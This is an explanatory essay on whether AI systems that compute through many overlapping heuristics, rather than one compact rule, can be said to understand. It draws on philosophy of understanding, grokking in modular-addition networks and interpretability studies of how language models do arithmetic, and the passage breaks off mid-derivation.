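# Can a system that relies on many overlapping heuristics understand?

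## Understanding, heuristics and compact mechanisms

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on and connect with one another, which takes more than knowing separate facts about it. The philosopher Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, illustrates the difference with three students of addition. The first has memorised a large number of sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12 and 13 + 9 = 22. She can answer many questions correctly, but knowing 7 + 5 doesn't help her with 8 + 5. The second has learned to line up the digits and carry, which works for any two numbers, so she has less to remember and can do more. The third can also explain why carrying works, because she can derive it from the place-value system, in which a digit's position determines whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. Freeborn denies that the first student understands addition, and ranks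 the third student above the second.

Suppose there is a fourth student, whom Freeborn does not describe, who never learned to carry. She is good at estimating the rough size of a sum, and she knows how last digits behave. Given 47 + 38, she judges that the answer is somewhere in the eighties, recalls that a 7 and an 8 make a number ending in 5, and writes 85. She gets most two-digit sums right, including sums she has never seen, but she is occasionally wrong by exactly ten because she misjudged the size. Does she understand addition?

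Her sense of size is a heuristic, a rule that gives a right or nearly right result for some cases and no guarantee for the rest. A bag of heuristics is a collection of such rules whose combined output produces the behaviour, with no single general procedure behind it. Carrying is a compact mechanism, meaning one procedure that works the same way for every case it covers and is short to describe compared with the number of those cases. Researchers who examine the inside of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often found something closer to the fourth student's method than to carrying. The question is whether a system that works like that can understand what it handles, or whether understanding requires a compact mechanism.

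Researchers were divided about machine understanding before most of this evidence existed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey from that year that asked people working on language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Since the claim was about what is possible in principle, better models alone do not settle it, and both sides can cite the models' uneven record. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how people see a model solve a hard problem and ask how it could do so without understanding, then see it fail at an easy one and ask how it could fail if it understood anything.

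### What understanding is a relation between

Most philosophers who write about understanding start from the idea of connection. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace this idea through Wittgenstein, who spoke of "seeing connections", and through the Latin roots of "comprehend", which mean to seize together. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, reports a view on which understanding consists in grasping how pieces of information relate and fit together. Understanding even a single event requires making connections. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people make sense of a spilled cup of coffee by connecting it with a knee that jostled the table.

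The philosopher James Woodward offers one way to make "connection" more precise. For him, grasping how things connect means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The student who carries can say at once how the answer to 47 + 38 changes if the 47 becomes 48. The memoriser can do this only if 48 + 38 is on her list. The fourth student can usually do it too, which is one reason her case is harder than the memoriser's.

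In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to specify both. The system might be a whole class of models, one trained model, a trained model with access to tools, or a model together with the person who writes its instructions. The choice matters because a language model that is bad at long sums may be part of a larger system, the model plus a calculator, that gets them right. Similarly, if the target is "language", that could mean the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax, and a system might do well with one and badly with the other. Freeborn narrows the target further, to particular properties of a thing, so that someone may understand the shape of a planet's orbit without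 knowing why it has that shape.

The relation also comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates from the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of Mars and Venus by interpolating between entries in his excellent records. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Gauss explained the square by the fact that a field spreading evenly in all directions from a point in three-dimensional space thins out at that rate. Each successor explained something his predecessor had to take as given, and also accounted for more with fewer principles, so we cannot tell from this example which of the two improvements deepened understanding.

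If understanding comes in degrees, "does it understand?" may lack a yes-or-no answer even when we know all the facts. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a philosophical paper on understanding whole subject matters, lists several things that can vary: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person's commitment to it is. Where to set the threshold for saying outright that someone understands is a separate question.

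### What is inside a system and what it can do

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. Model-based accounts hold that understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Ability-based accounts hold that it depends on what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems or answer questions about altered cases. Some philosophers also require felt experience, or that the system acquired its competence through the right sort of contact with the target. Either requirement can be added to either kind of account.

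Two imaginary systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for each number of seconds and returns the matching entry. It works like a small version of the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which carries on a conversation entirely from stored answers. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. This formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observed distances, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%.

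Two scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that it is LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and concludes that it is EQUATION, because its formula captures something about how the distances come about that is at best implicit in the table. Running the same test again would not settle the disagreement, because they differ over whether performance is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

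Dr Benchmark could change that verdict, though, because EQUATION gives a good answer about a time that is not in the table, while LOOK-UP gives none. EQUATION therefore also does better on an ability-based account that counts generalisation, which is correct performance on cases outside the data a system started with. The two families often agree about a lookup table because performance on new cases matters so much in practice.

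One problem for accounts based on internal properties is that a property might be present and do nothing. If a brain scan showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she kept misapplying the law, few teachers would say that she understood it. It is also hard to establish which internal properties a system has, and Chen and colleagues warn that the existing techniques work only under limited conditions and can mislead. The difficulty for ability-based accounts is inferring a general ability from a finite set of results. Success at predicting falls in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Many accounts combine the two approaches. Freeborn's requires both an internal model that tracks a property of the target without having memorised it and the ability to derive that property from the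 model.

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are extreme cases, and a bag of heuristics resembles neither very closely. A third system, PIECES, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss, comes nearer. It holds five straight-line rules, one for each of the first five seconds of a fall. Between one and two seconds, the rule is to multiply the seconds by 14.7 and subtract 9.8. For a fall of 1.5 seconds PIECES gives 12.25 metres, where the formula (with g at 9.8 metres per second squared) gives about 11.03. So it answers questions that LOOK-UP cannot, and its answers are roughly right. Past five seconds it can only extend its last line, and at ten seconds it gives 343 metres where the formula gives 490.

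PIECES is less artificial than it looks. As Freeborn explains, a simple neural network built from the most common type of artificial neuron computes a function of this kind, made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. PIECES handles new cases correctly inside its range but not outside it. Within each piece, distance does depend on time, but nothing in the system relates the pieces to one another or identifies them as results of one law. The accounts don't clearly settle whether PIECES understands unless we also decide which abilities or internal properties matter.

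### Four properties that "redundant heuristics" runs together

People often describe what researchers find in language models as a mass of redundant heuristics, and then argue about whether it could amount to understanding. This description covers four properties that a system can have separately, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

A system is redundant when several of its mechanisms do the same job, so that removing one does little harm. Two copies of EQUATION running side by side are redundant, because deleting either leaves the answers unchanged. Yet the pair is as accurate as a single copy, applies one law to every case, and takes only a few more words to describe.

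In a patchwork, each mechanism handles only its own part of the cases. An income tax with bands is a patchwork because each slice of income has its own rate. It is also exact, since the bands define the tax. It has no redundancy, because if the top rate were removed, nothing else in the schedule would supply it.

An approximation needs neither of these. EQUATION is one short formula with no spare parts or special regions, yet it is inaccurate for objects falling through air. Scientific models are often approximate in this way, and few people think that ignoring air resistance means a physicist doesn't understand falling.

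Length of description is the hardest of these properties to picture on its own, because systems with long descriptions are so often patchworks. A cipher can have a long description without being a patchwork. It may put every message through the same long series of arbitrary steps. The result is exact, no step repeats the work of another, and no message gets special treatment, but the description is still long because no shorter one would do.

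Information theory gives length a precise measure. Write D for the data, H for a rule, L(H) for the number of bits needed to state the rule, and L(D | H) for the number needed to state whatever the rule leaves out or gets wrong. A rule compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, only if the rule plus its corrections takes fewer bits than a plain list. Suppose that a table of falls spends 20 bits on each distance, that the formula for falling takes 200 bits to state, and that correcting it for air takes 5 bits per fall. For 100 falls the table needs 2,000 bits and the formula with its corrections 700. For 1,000 falls the figures are 20,000 and 5,200. The table grows with the number of cases, which is how Freeborn characterises memorisation: the length of the description follows the amount of data and owes nothing to how simple the regularity behind it is. A patchwork such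 as PIECES falls in between. It compresses within each region and misses the wider regularity that would have compressed the whole.

A short rule can still be the wrong one. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a language model called BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument, and BERT came close to human scores. Other researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When they altered the data to remove such clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. A rule like "prefer the statement without 'not'" is short, but it has nothing to do with the argument. Freeborn accordingly treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the rule must also capture something stable about the target.

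The four properties give a better grip on the fourth student. She has no redundancy, since she would be lost without either of her rules. She is not much of a patchwork, because both rules apply to every sum. Her knowledge need not take long to describe either: the student who carries has to know the same facts about pairs of digits. What sets her apart is that one of her rules is approximate, and that she has nothing to fall back on when it fails. Someone who refuses to credit her with understanding is probably objecting to that, and ought to say why the same objection does not apply to EQUATION. (A possible answer is that EQUATION errs for a reason one can state, air resistance, while her errors follow no such pattern.)

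### Three things that can be parsimonious

Parsimony means using as few principles, or as short a description, as the facts allow. It can be a property of the system's mechanism, of the subject the system deals with, or of our explanation of the system. People arguing about machine understanding easily confuse the three.

Some subjects are more regular than others. Addition follows a simple rule, but a telephone directory has almost no regularity, so even a clerk who knew it perfectly would have to know it entry by entry. The length of the clerk's mechanism reflects the subject, not a flaw in the clerk. A complex mechanism is more telling when the subject is simple. Freeborn gives the example of a sphere approximated by a thousand flat tiles. The tiled surface may match the sphere closely, but nothing in it encodes the fact that a sphere looks the same from every side.

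An enormous mechanism can have a short explanation. "It finds the entry and reads it out" explains LOOK-UP completely, however many entries the table has. Conversely, a compact mechanism may be so hard to identify among a network's numbers that a correct account of it takes many pages to justify.

Freeborn recounts a dispute over whether neural networks can be explained. Prasetya (2022) started from the view that to explain is to derive many facts from few patterns of reasoning. Explaining a neural network's output requires tracing millions of particular values through that one network, and such a derivation applies to hardly anything else, so he concluded that on this view neural networks are not explainable. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation, and that the methods researchers use to analyse networks are themselves unifying because they carry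 over from one network to another. Both arguments concern the explanations people give, whereas Freeborn focuses on the network's own organisation, which in some networks consists of many separate parts and in others follows one simple structure throughout. Chen and colleagues likewise treat people's understanding of a machine as separate from the machine's understanding of anything.

### Inside a language model, and how to test a claim about it

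A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives stretches of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make such errors smaller. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the objective of predicting the next token does little to determine how the network meets it. A table of memorised phrases, a bag of heuristics or a general procedure would each lower the error, so researchers have to investigate a given model to find out which of them it contains.

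Beckmann and Queloz describe the usual design by following one token through it. The token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to the list and leaves the earlier content in place. Two types of layer alternate. One type contains attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones and copy over relevant information. When "water", "mud" and "fish" appear near "bank", attention heads can bring in the information that the bank belongs to a river. The other type contains neurons, small units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a signal when the total is high enough. The neurons combine what the heads have gathered and add associations encoded in the weights, such as the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. At the end, the network converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

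Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, based on its activity and weights. Researchers look for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Attention heads and neurons may be active during addition without contributing to it, so researchers intervene on the network to test whether they do. In ablation, they switch off selected parts and measure the effect on the model's performance. They can switch off a proposed circuit to see what the rest of the network can still do, or switch off everything else to see how well the circuit performs alone.

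The four properties affect the results of an ablation experiment differently. If a part belongs to a patchwork, switching it off should impair performance on one group of cases and spare the others. If a small circuit alone does nearly as well as the whole network, the mechanism behind the behaviour is probably short to describe. Redundancy can make the results misleading, because when two mechanisms do the same job, removing either changes little, and a researcher who tested them only one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Approximation shows up in the model's errors on the task, and ablation adds nothing unless the researcher can tie particular errors to particular parts.

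## How one network learned a single rule for modular addition

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is more than 112, so we subtract 113 and get 13. The rule is short, and researchers can test a network on every case because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The clearest known example of a compact mechanism in a neural network comes from this task.

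In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. They used 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, for training and held back the rest for testing. Each number was a separate token, so the input didn't show that 55 is next to 56. As Freeborn points out, pairs with the same answer don't look alike either. For example, on an ordinary clock, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both give 3. A network that treated each new pair like the most similar pair in its training set would fail.

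After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them. Its accuracy on the held-back pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then climbed to nearly 100% at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

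### Adding by rotation

The network's method is easiest to follow on a circle. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around it, each step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. Then 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2, which add up to 401.4. Subtracting a full turn, which is equivalent to subtracting 113 from the sum of the numbers, leaves 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

The network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the school identities for the sum of two angles. Write a and b for the two numbers and w for the angle of one step, so that the numbers stand at the angles A = wa and B = wb. The first coordinate of their sum is then

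cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the second coordinate is

sin(A + B) = cos A sin B + sin A cos B.

The coordinates of 55 are (−0.997, 0.083) and those of 71 are (−0.692, −0.722). Putting them into the identities gives (0.750, 0.662), the coordinates of 13. The attention heads and the neurons do the multiplications. A head multiplies what it copies by how strongly it attends, and in this network both depend on the input numbers.

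To turn a position into an answer, the network gives every candidate c from 0 to 112 the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. By another trigonometric identity, this score equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), which is easy to compute because the network's final weights can store the values of cos(wc) and sin(wc).

This barely works with a single circle. The answer 13 scores 1, and 14, which is 3.19 degrees away, scores 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the calculation could reverse their order. The network therefore uses several circles. On a circle of frequency k, each step is k times as long, so w becomes 2πk/113 radians. Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

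At frequency 14 one step is 44.6 degrees, which puts 13 and 14 well apart. But eight steps come to 356.8 degrees, nearly a full turn, so now 21 lands right beside 13. Every frequency has this trouble somewhere, because 113 points on one circle must have close neighbours. The neighbours differ from frequency to frequency, though, so adding the scores separates the right answer from all of them. For 55 + 71 the scores work out as follows, if the five frequencies count equally:

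| Frequency | Score of 13 | Score of 14 | Score of 21 | Score of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The next-highest totals are for 29 and 110, which tie. The total for 13 is now 2.41 higher, up from a lead of 0.002 with a single circle. The real network weights its frequencies unequally, which changes the totals, but 13 scores highest at every frequency, so it has the highest total for any positive weights.

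### What the ablations showed

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas it gives for them, and the network's accuracy did not change. They then found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's final scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever else remained in the network was making its answers slightly worse.

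The researchers explained the delayed jump by repeating the same deletions throughout training and tracking two quantities. Restricted loss, the error when only the five frequencies remain, measures how good the rotation rule has become. Excluded loss, the error on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, measures how well the network can still do from memory.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss. The network was memorising, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses on both sets of pairs stayed flat. In this phase, which Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, the network came to rely on rotation for pairs it had already memorised. During clean-up, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised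 answers faded and the weights shrank sharply. Accuracy on the held-back pairs jumped only at this stage.

Most of the rule was therefore in place before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up to this work, attributes the network's poor performance before clean-up to noise from the memorised answers, which overwhelmed the general algorithm. For about 8,000 passes, the network applied both a table of answers and a general procedure to the same sums. Someone who tested it on new pairs at pass 8,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

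### The pressure towards a simpler solution

The network loses answers it already had right because of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that a large weight survives only if it keeps reducing the error. Without weight decay or some substitute, the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised on this task. They speculate that a memorised table needs more weight for each pair it covers, while the rotation rule needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so with enough pairs the rule can get the training set right with less weight.

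Several of their other runs fit this explanation. When the training set held 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised at once, with little or no memorising phase. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. On a clock of 401 hours, 30% of the pairs makes a much longer table, and the network again generalised at once. On a clock of 53 hours the table is short, and the usual weight decay was too weak to remove it, but five times as much was enough.

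Small weights are not quite the same as a short description, however. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure description length more directly in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They rounded and simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the information the network needs to do what it does. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, this size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. It tended to stay high in networks without any pressure towards simplicity, and those networks never generalised.

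The finding depends on careful measurement. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat line, because random detail left over from training hides everything else. Rounding alone missed the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks that had only weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues got their main curves from networks trained with added noise and a penalty they designed to favour simpler weights. They note that weight decay pushes towards short descriptions only indirectly, because a network can keep its weights small and still store information in their fine detail.

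### Clocks, pizzas and the number of mechanisms

Other networks reach perfect accuracy on the same kind of task in other ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks on addition modulo 59, an ordinary small transformer and one whose attention was fixed so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. The ordinary one used rotation, which the paper calls the Clock. The other also placed the numbers on circles, but took the midpoint between its two inputs. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, which neurons can do without multiplying.

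On a single circle, the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish the sums of pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoints all fall on the centre. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got every sum right.

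By a strict measure, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was lower in deeper networks. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found some version of rotation in every network that generalised under weight decay, perhaps because they did not alter the attention. Some networks do learn a single rule, but whether they do may depend a good deal on the set-up.

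The rotation network runs five circles side by side, but they all follow one procedure, and every circle contributes to every sum. A single circle would be enough if the network's arithmetic were exact. Because it isn't, deleting any one of the five raises the error, so the circles work like repeated measurements with different instruments. The network can be described by stating the procedure once and listing the five frequencies. Runs from other random starting points settled on three or four frequencies, and on different ones, so the particular list is not part of the rule.

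The Pizza algorithm is harder to describe as a single rule. Each of its circles is a heuristic that gives the right answer for some pairs of inputs and fails for others, and the network succeeds by combining several circles. But they are all the same heuristic with a different number plugged in, so one short description still covers them all. A network can therefore be made of heuristics and still follow a general procedure.

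The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies, for example, that the remainders on division by 3 and 5 determine any number below 15. Each remainder leaves an evenly spaced set of candidates, and only one number belongs to both sets. Similarly, in the table above, the numbers 13, 21 and 29 are eight apart, and frequency 14 barely distinguishes them, but the other frequencies eliminate 21 and 29. If the paper is right, whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes it. Clock and Pizza networks use different operations, since one multiplies and the other averages, but both narrow down candidates in the same way.

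### Why networks usually stop short of one rule

Freeborn thinks such outcomes are the exception. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep learning systems typically understand a subject in fragments, through separate components that each work locally. He tries to explain why with his conditionality thesis.

A large network can fit its data in many ways, and some of these are patchworks of heuristics. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can memorise random labels. Training tends to reach patchworks early because it proceeds by small adjustments, and fitting each group of cases separately is easier than finding what all the groups have in common. Image classifiers, for instance, often rely on texture or background when the object's shape is what matters. Once a patchwork is in place, it is stable. If the network already gets every training example right,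 a general rule would not lower the error further, so reducing the error doesn't move the network towards one.

Freeborn identifies two conditions that can lead a network to replace a patchwork of heuristics with a single rule. Training must keep pushing the network towards compression, as weight decay did here, and the subject must contain a simple regularity that the network can represent. He tentatively adds that the form of the input may matter, since giving each number its own token preserves the structure of the arithmetic. Where the conditions are missing, he expects the patchwork to persist, and he cites the heuristics that researchers have found behind arithmetic in large language models.

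Modular addition fits this thesis less neatly than Freeborn suggests. When trained on 60% of the pairs, the network generalised at once, so the patchwork does not always come first, and the number of examples probably belongs among the conditions. Freeborn warns that adding parameters won't cure fragmentation ("A larger patchwork is still a patchwork"), but adding examples is different. He also describes the network as reorganising its memorised associations into a rule, whereas the measurements show the rule growing alongside them.

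Both conditions can also be hard to check independently. Nanda and colleagues mention work in which grokking occurred without weight decay, through instabilities in training, and they suggest that the instabilities acted as a hidden pressure towards simplicity. If we can credit any network that generalises with hidden pressure, the thesis loses some of its content. Regularity is hard to check too, because although mathematicians knew the rule for modular addition in advance, nobody knows whether a comparably simple rule underlies other subjects, such as English usage. A network that learned a patchwork of heuristics for English might have done so because of the subject, not a shortcoming in its training.

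Freeborn calls his claim a tendency, not a law, and he does not think local components rule out understanding. He says they can track genuine structure if they are coherently organised. In his longer treatment, he holds that fractured understanding is still real understanding, and that some networks have a deeper understanding.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

If a patchwork network and a unified one give the same answers, what difference is there between them? *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each draw a single image, a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron also responds to every position, so researchers can display its activity as a picture too and see how the network builds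 the skull.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard layered form without changing what it computes, then used conventional training to make a second network produce the same image. The two networks represented that image differently. The bred network came close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which each key regularity appears once and independent things stay separate. The trained network had a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that one concept is split into disconnected pieces. Entangled means that things that should vary independently affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it.

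Kumar and colleagues call the fractured pieces redundant because several do the same kind of work. In this report's terms, they are closer to a patchwork, since each piece serves its own contexts and removing it would hurt performance there. One of the researchers' examples is a network with separate modules for arithmetic in calculus and in physics. If further training improved the calculus module, the physics module would not improve.

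When Kumar and colleagues changed the networks' weights, the underlying concepts of the image varied far better in the bred networks than in the trained ones. Tests of the original output could not have revealed this, because the two outputs were identical everywhere. Woodward's account of grasping connections would lead one to look for this kind of difference, which concerns what would happen under a change. However, their paper is a position paper, and its evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Its application to language models is a hypothesis, and Kumar and colleagues say that gradient-based training need not always produce the weaker result seen in the trained networks.

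*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links unified representations to a lower risk of losing old skills while learning new ones, but it also describes them as rare among all the solutions to a given problem, which is close to Freeborn's point about availability. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training objective that rewards the kind of regularity found in the Picbreeder networks, in effect an artificial version of Freeborn's pressure towards compression.

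*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a more favourable result for ordinary training. In its experiments, transformers were trained in the standard way, to predict the next token, on sequences generated by several processes at once. A network could either track every combination of the processes' states jointly, in 242 dimensions, or represent each process separately, in 10 dimensions overall. The transformers learned the separate, or factored, form. This is evidence against entanglement as the general rule, but weaker evidence against fracture, because a network can keep different concepts apart and still store one of them in several places.

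## How language models add, recall facts and track a game with many heuristics

The modular addition network had a single task and constant pressure towards a simple solution. Large language models learn arithmetic from whatever sums occur in ordinary text, and the weights that do the adding also have to handle grammar, geography and everything else. Researchers have looked inside several of these models, dating from 2021 to 2024, to see how they add. In nearly all the experiments, the model had to give its answer in the next token, with no written working. The results therefore describe something like mental arithmetic, and are much weaker evidence about newer models that reason at length in writing before they answer.

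### Neurons that respond to patterns in numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or from memory. They studied four models, concentrating on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Their prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and all four operations. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. It reads each number up to 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits used in carrying.

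The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network mattered. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 then became less probable, or 38 more probable, the component was contributing to the answer. Few attention heads mattered (six were enough for addition), and they copied the two numbers and the operation to the last token. The layers of neurons in the second half of the network did the calculation. Together, these heads and layers reproduced 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when the researchers fixed every other component at its average output.

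Within those layers, about 200 neurons each, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that many neurons respond to simple patterns:

| Heuristic | When the neuron responds | Example |
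|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer falls in an interval | The answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 on division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | The answer ends in 64 |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same | 84 − 84, where the neuron raises the score of 0 |
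| Several answers (division only) | The answer belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. No single neuron determines the answer. For example, one neuron might respond to answers between 150 and 180, another to answers that end in 8, and a third to answers with a 5 in the tens place. Each would raise the scores of many numbers, but only 158 would get a boost from all three.

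The researchers sorted the neurons automatically, counting a neuron as an instance of a heuristic if the pairs of numbers that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the pairs that the heuristic picks out. On this test, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one heuristic. The figure depends on the researchers' choices. They drew up the list of heuristic types by eye and had no independent record of correct matches to check the threshold against, and a 60% overlap is a rather loose match.

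Better evidence comes from switching neurons off. In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type, such as those for an even first number. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on other sums. In a second experiment, they identified the heuristics that applied to each sum and removed only neurons of those types. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way reduced accuracy nearly to zero.

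Llama3-8B adds mostly by heuristics, and it adds well, at least on numbers up to 300. In a comparison of 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, more heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong, so a shortage of applicable heuristics doesn't seem to explain its errors. But the total boost those heuristics gave to the right answer was slightly smaller. A neuron may fail to activate on a sum that fits its pattern, or may add too little to the right answer's score.

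Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or were about to give way to a later one. They examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in training, from step 23,000, when it first showed good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually. Those that survived to the end already accounted, on average, for 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each earlier point, and there was no sign of a rival mechanism. Nothing like the grokking of the modular addition network occurred, and Freeborn's conditionality thesis would lead us to expect that absence. But the smaller network already got every training example right when it began to generalise. Pythia-6.9B had not reached that stage, since it got only 30% of additions right on the full range of numbers.

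### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using units called features, many of which respond to something people can recognise. They diagrammed how the features influenced one another during this sum, then tested the diagram by suppressing features in the original model. The second network had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

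The diagram shows several parallel paths. One works with approximate values, where features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another works only with last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for sums that end in 5. There is also a path of intermediate precision. The paths combine near the end of the network, and the model answers 95.

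The two paths together are enough to find the sum. If the estimate of 92 is within 4 of the true sum, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. This works for any sum because an estimate with an error of at most 4 leaves nine consecutive candidates, and no two of them share a last digit. With an error of up to 5, there are eleven candidates, and the first and last share a last digit, so the method can fail.

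Neither path could find the answer alone, so they are not redundant. They don't form a patchwork either, because both contribute to the same sum. The method is close to the fourth student's and in principle has the same weakness, which is that the estimate may be too far off. A trace of one sum doesn't show how often this happens in Claude.

The researchers' interventions support this picture, with one exception. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the estimate did not change, but the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for 9, the model should by the same reasoning have answered 92, from 6 plus 6, but it answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features disturbed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

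The "6 plus 9" feature is an entry in a lookup table for pairs of single digits. A network needs some such step because a neuron only sums its inputs and fires above a threshold. Write its total for the numbers a and b, less the threshold, as u(a) + v(b), and suppose that we want a neuron that fires exactly when the sum is 5. It must fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

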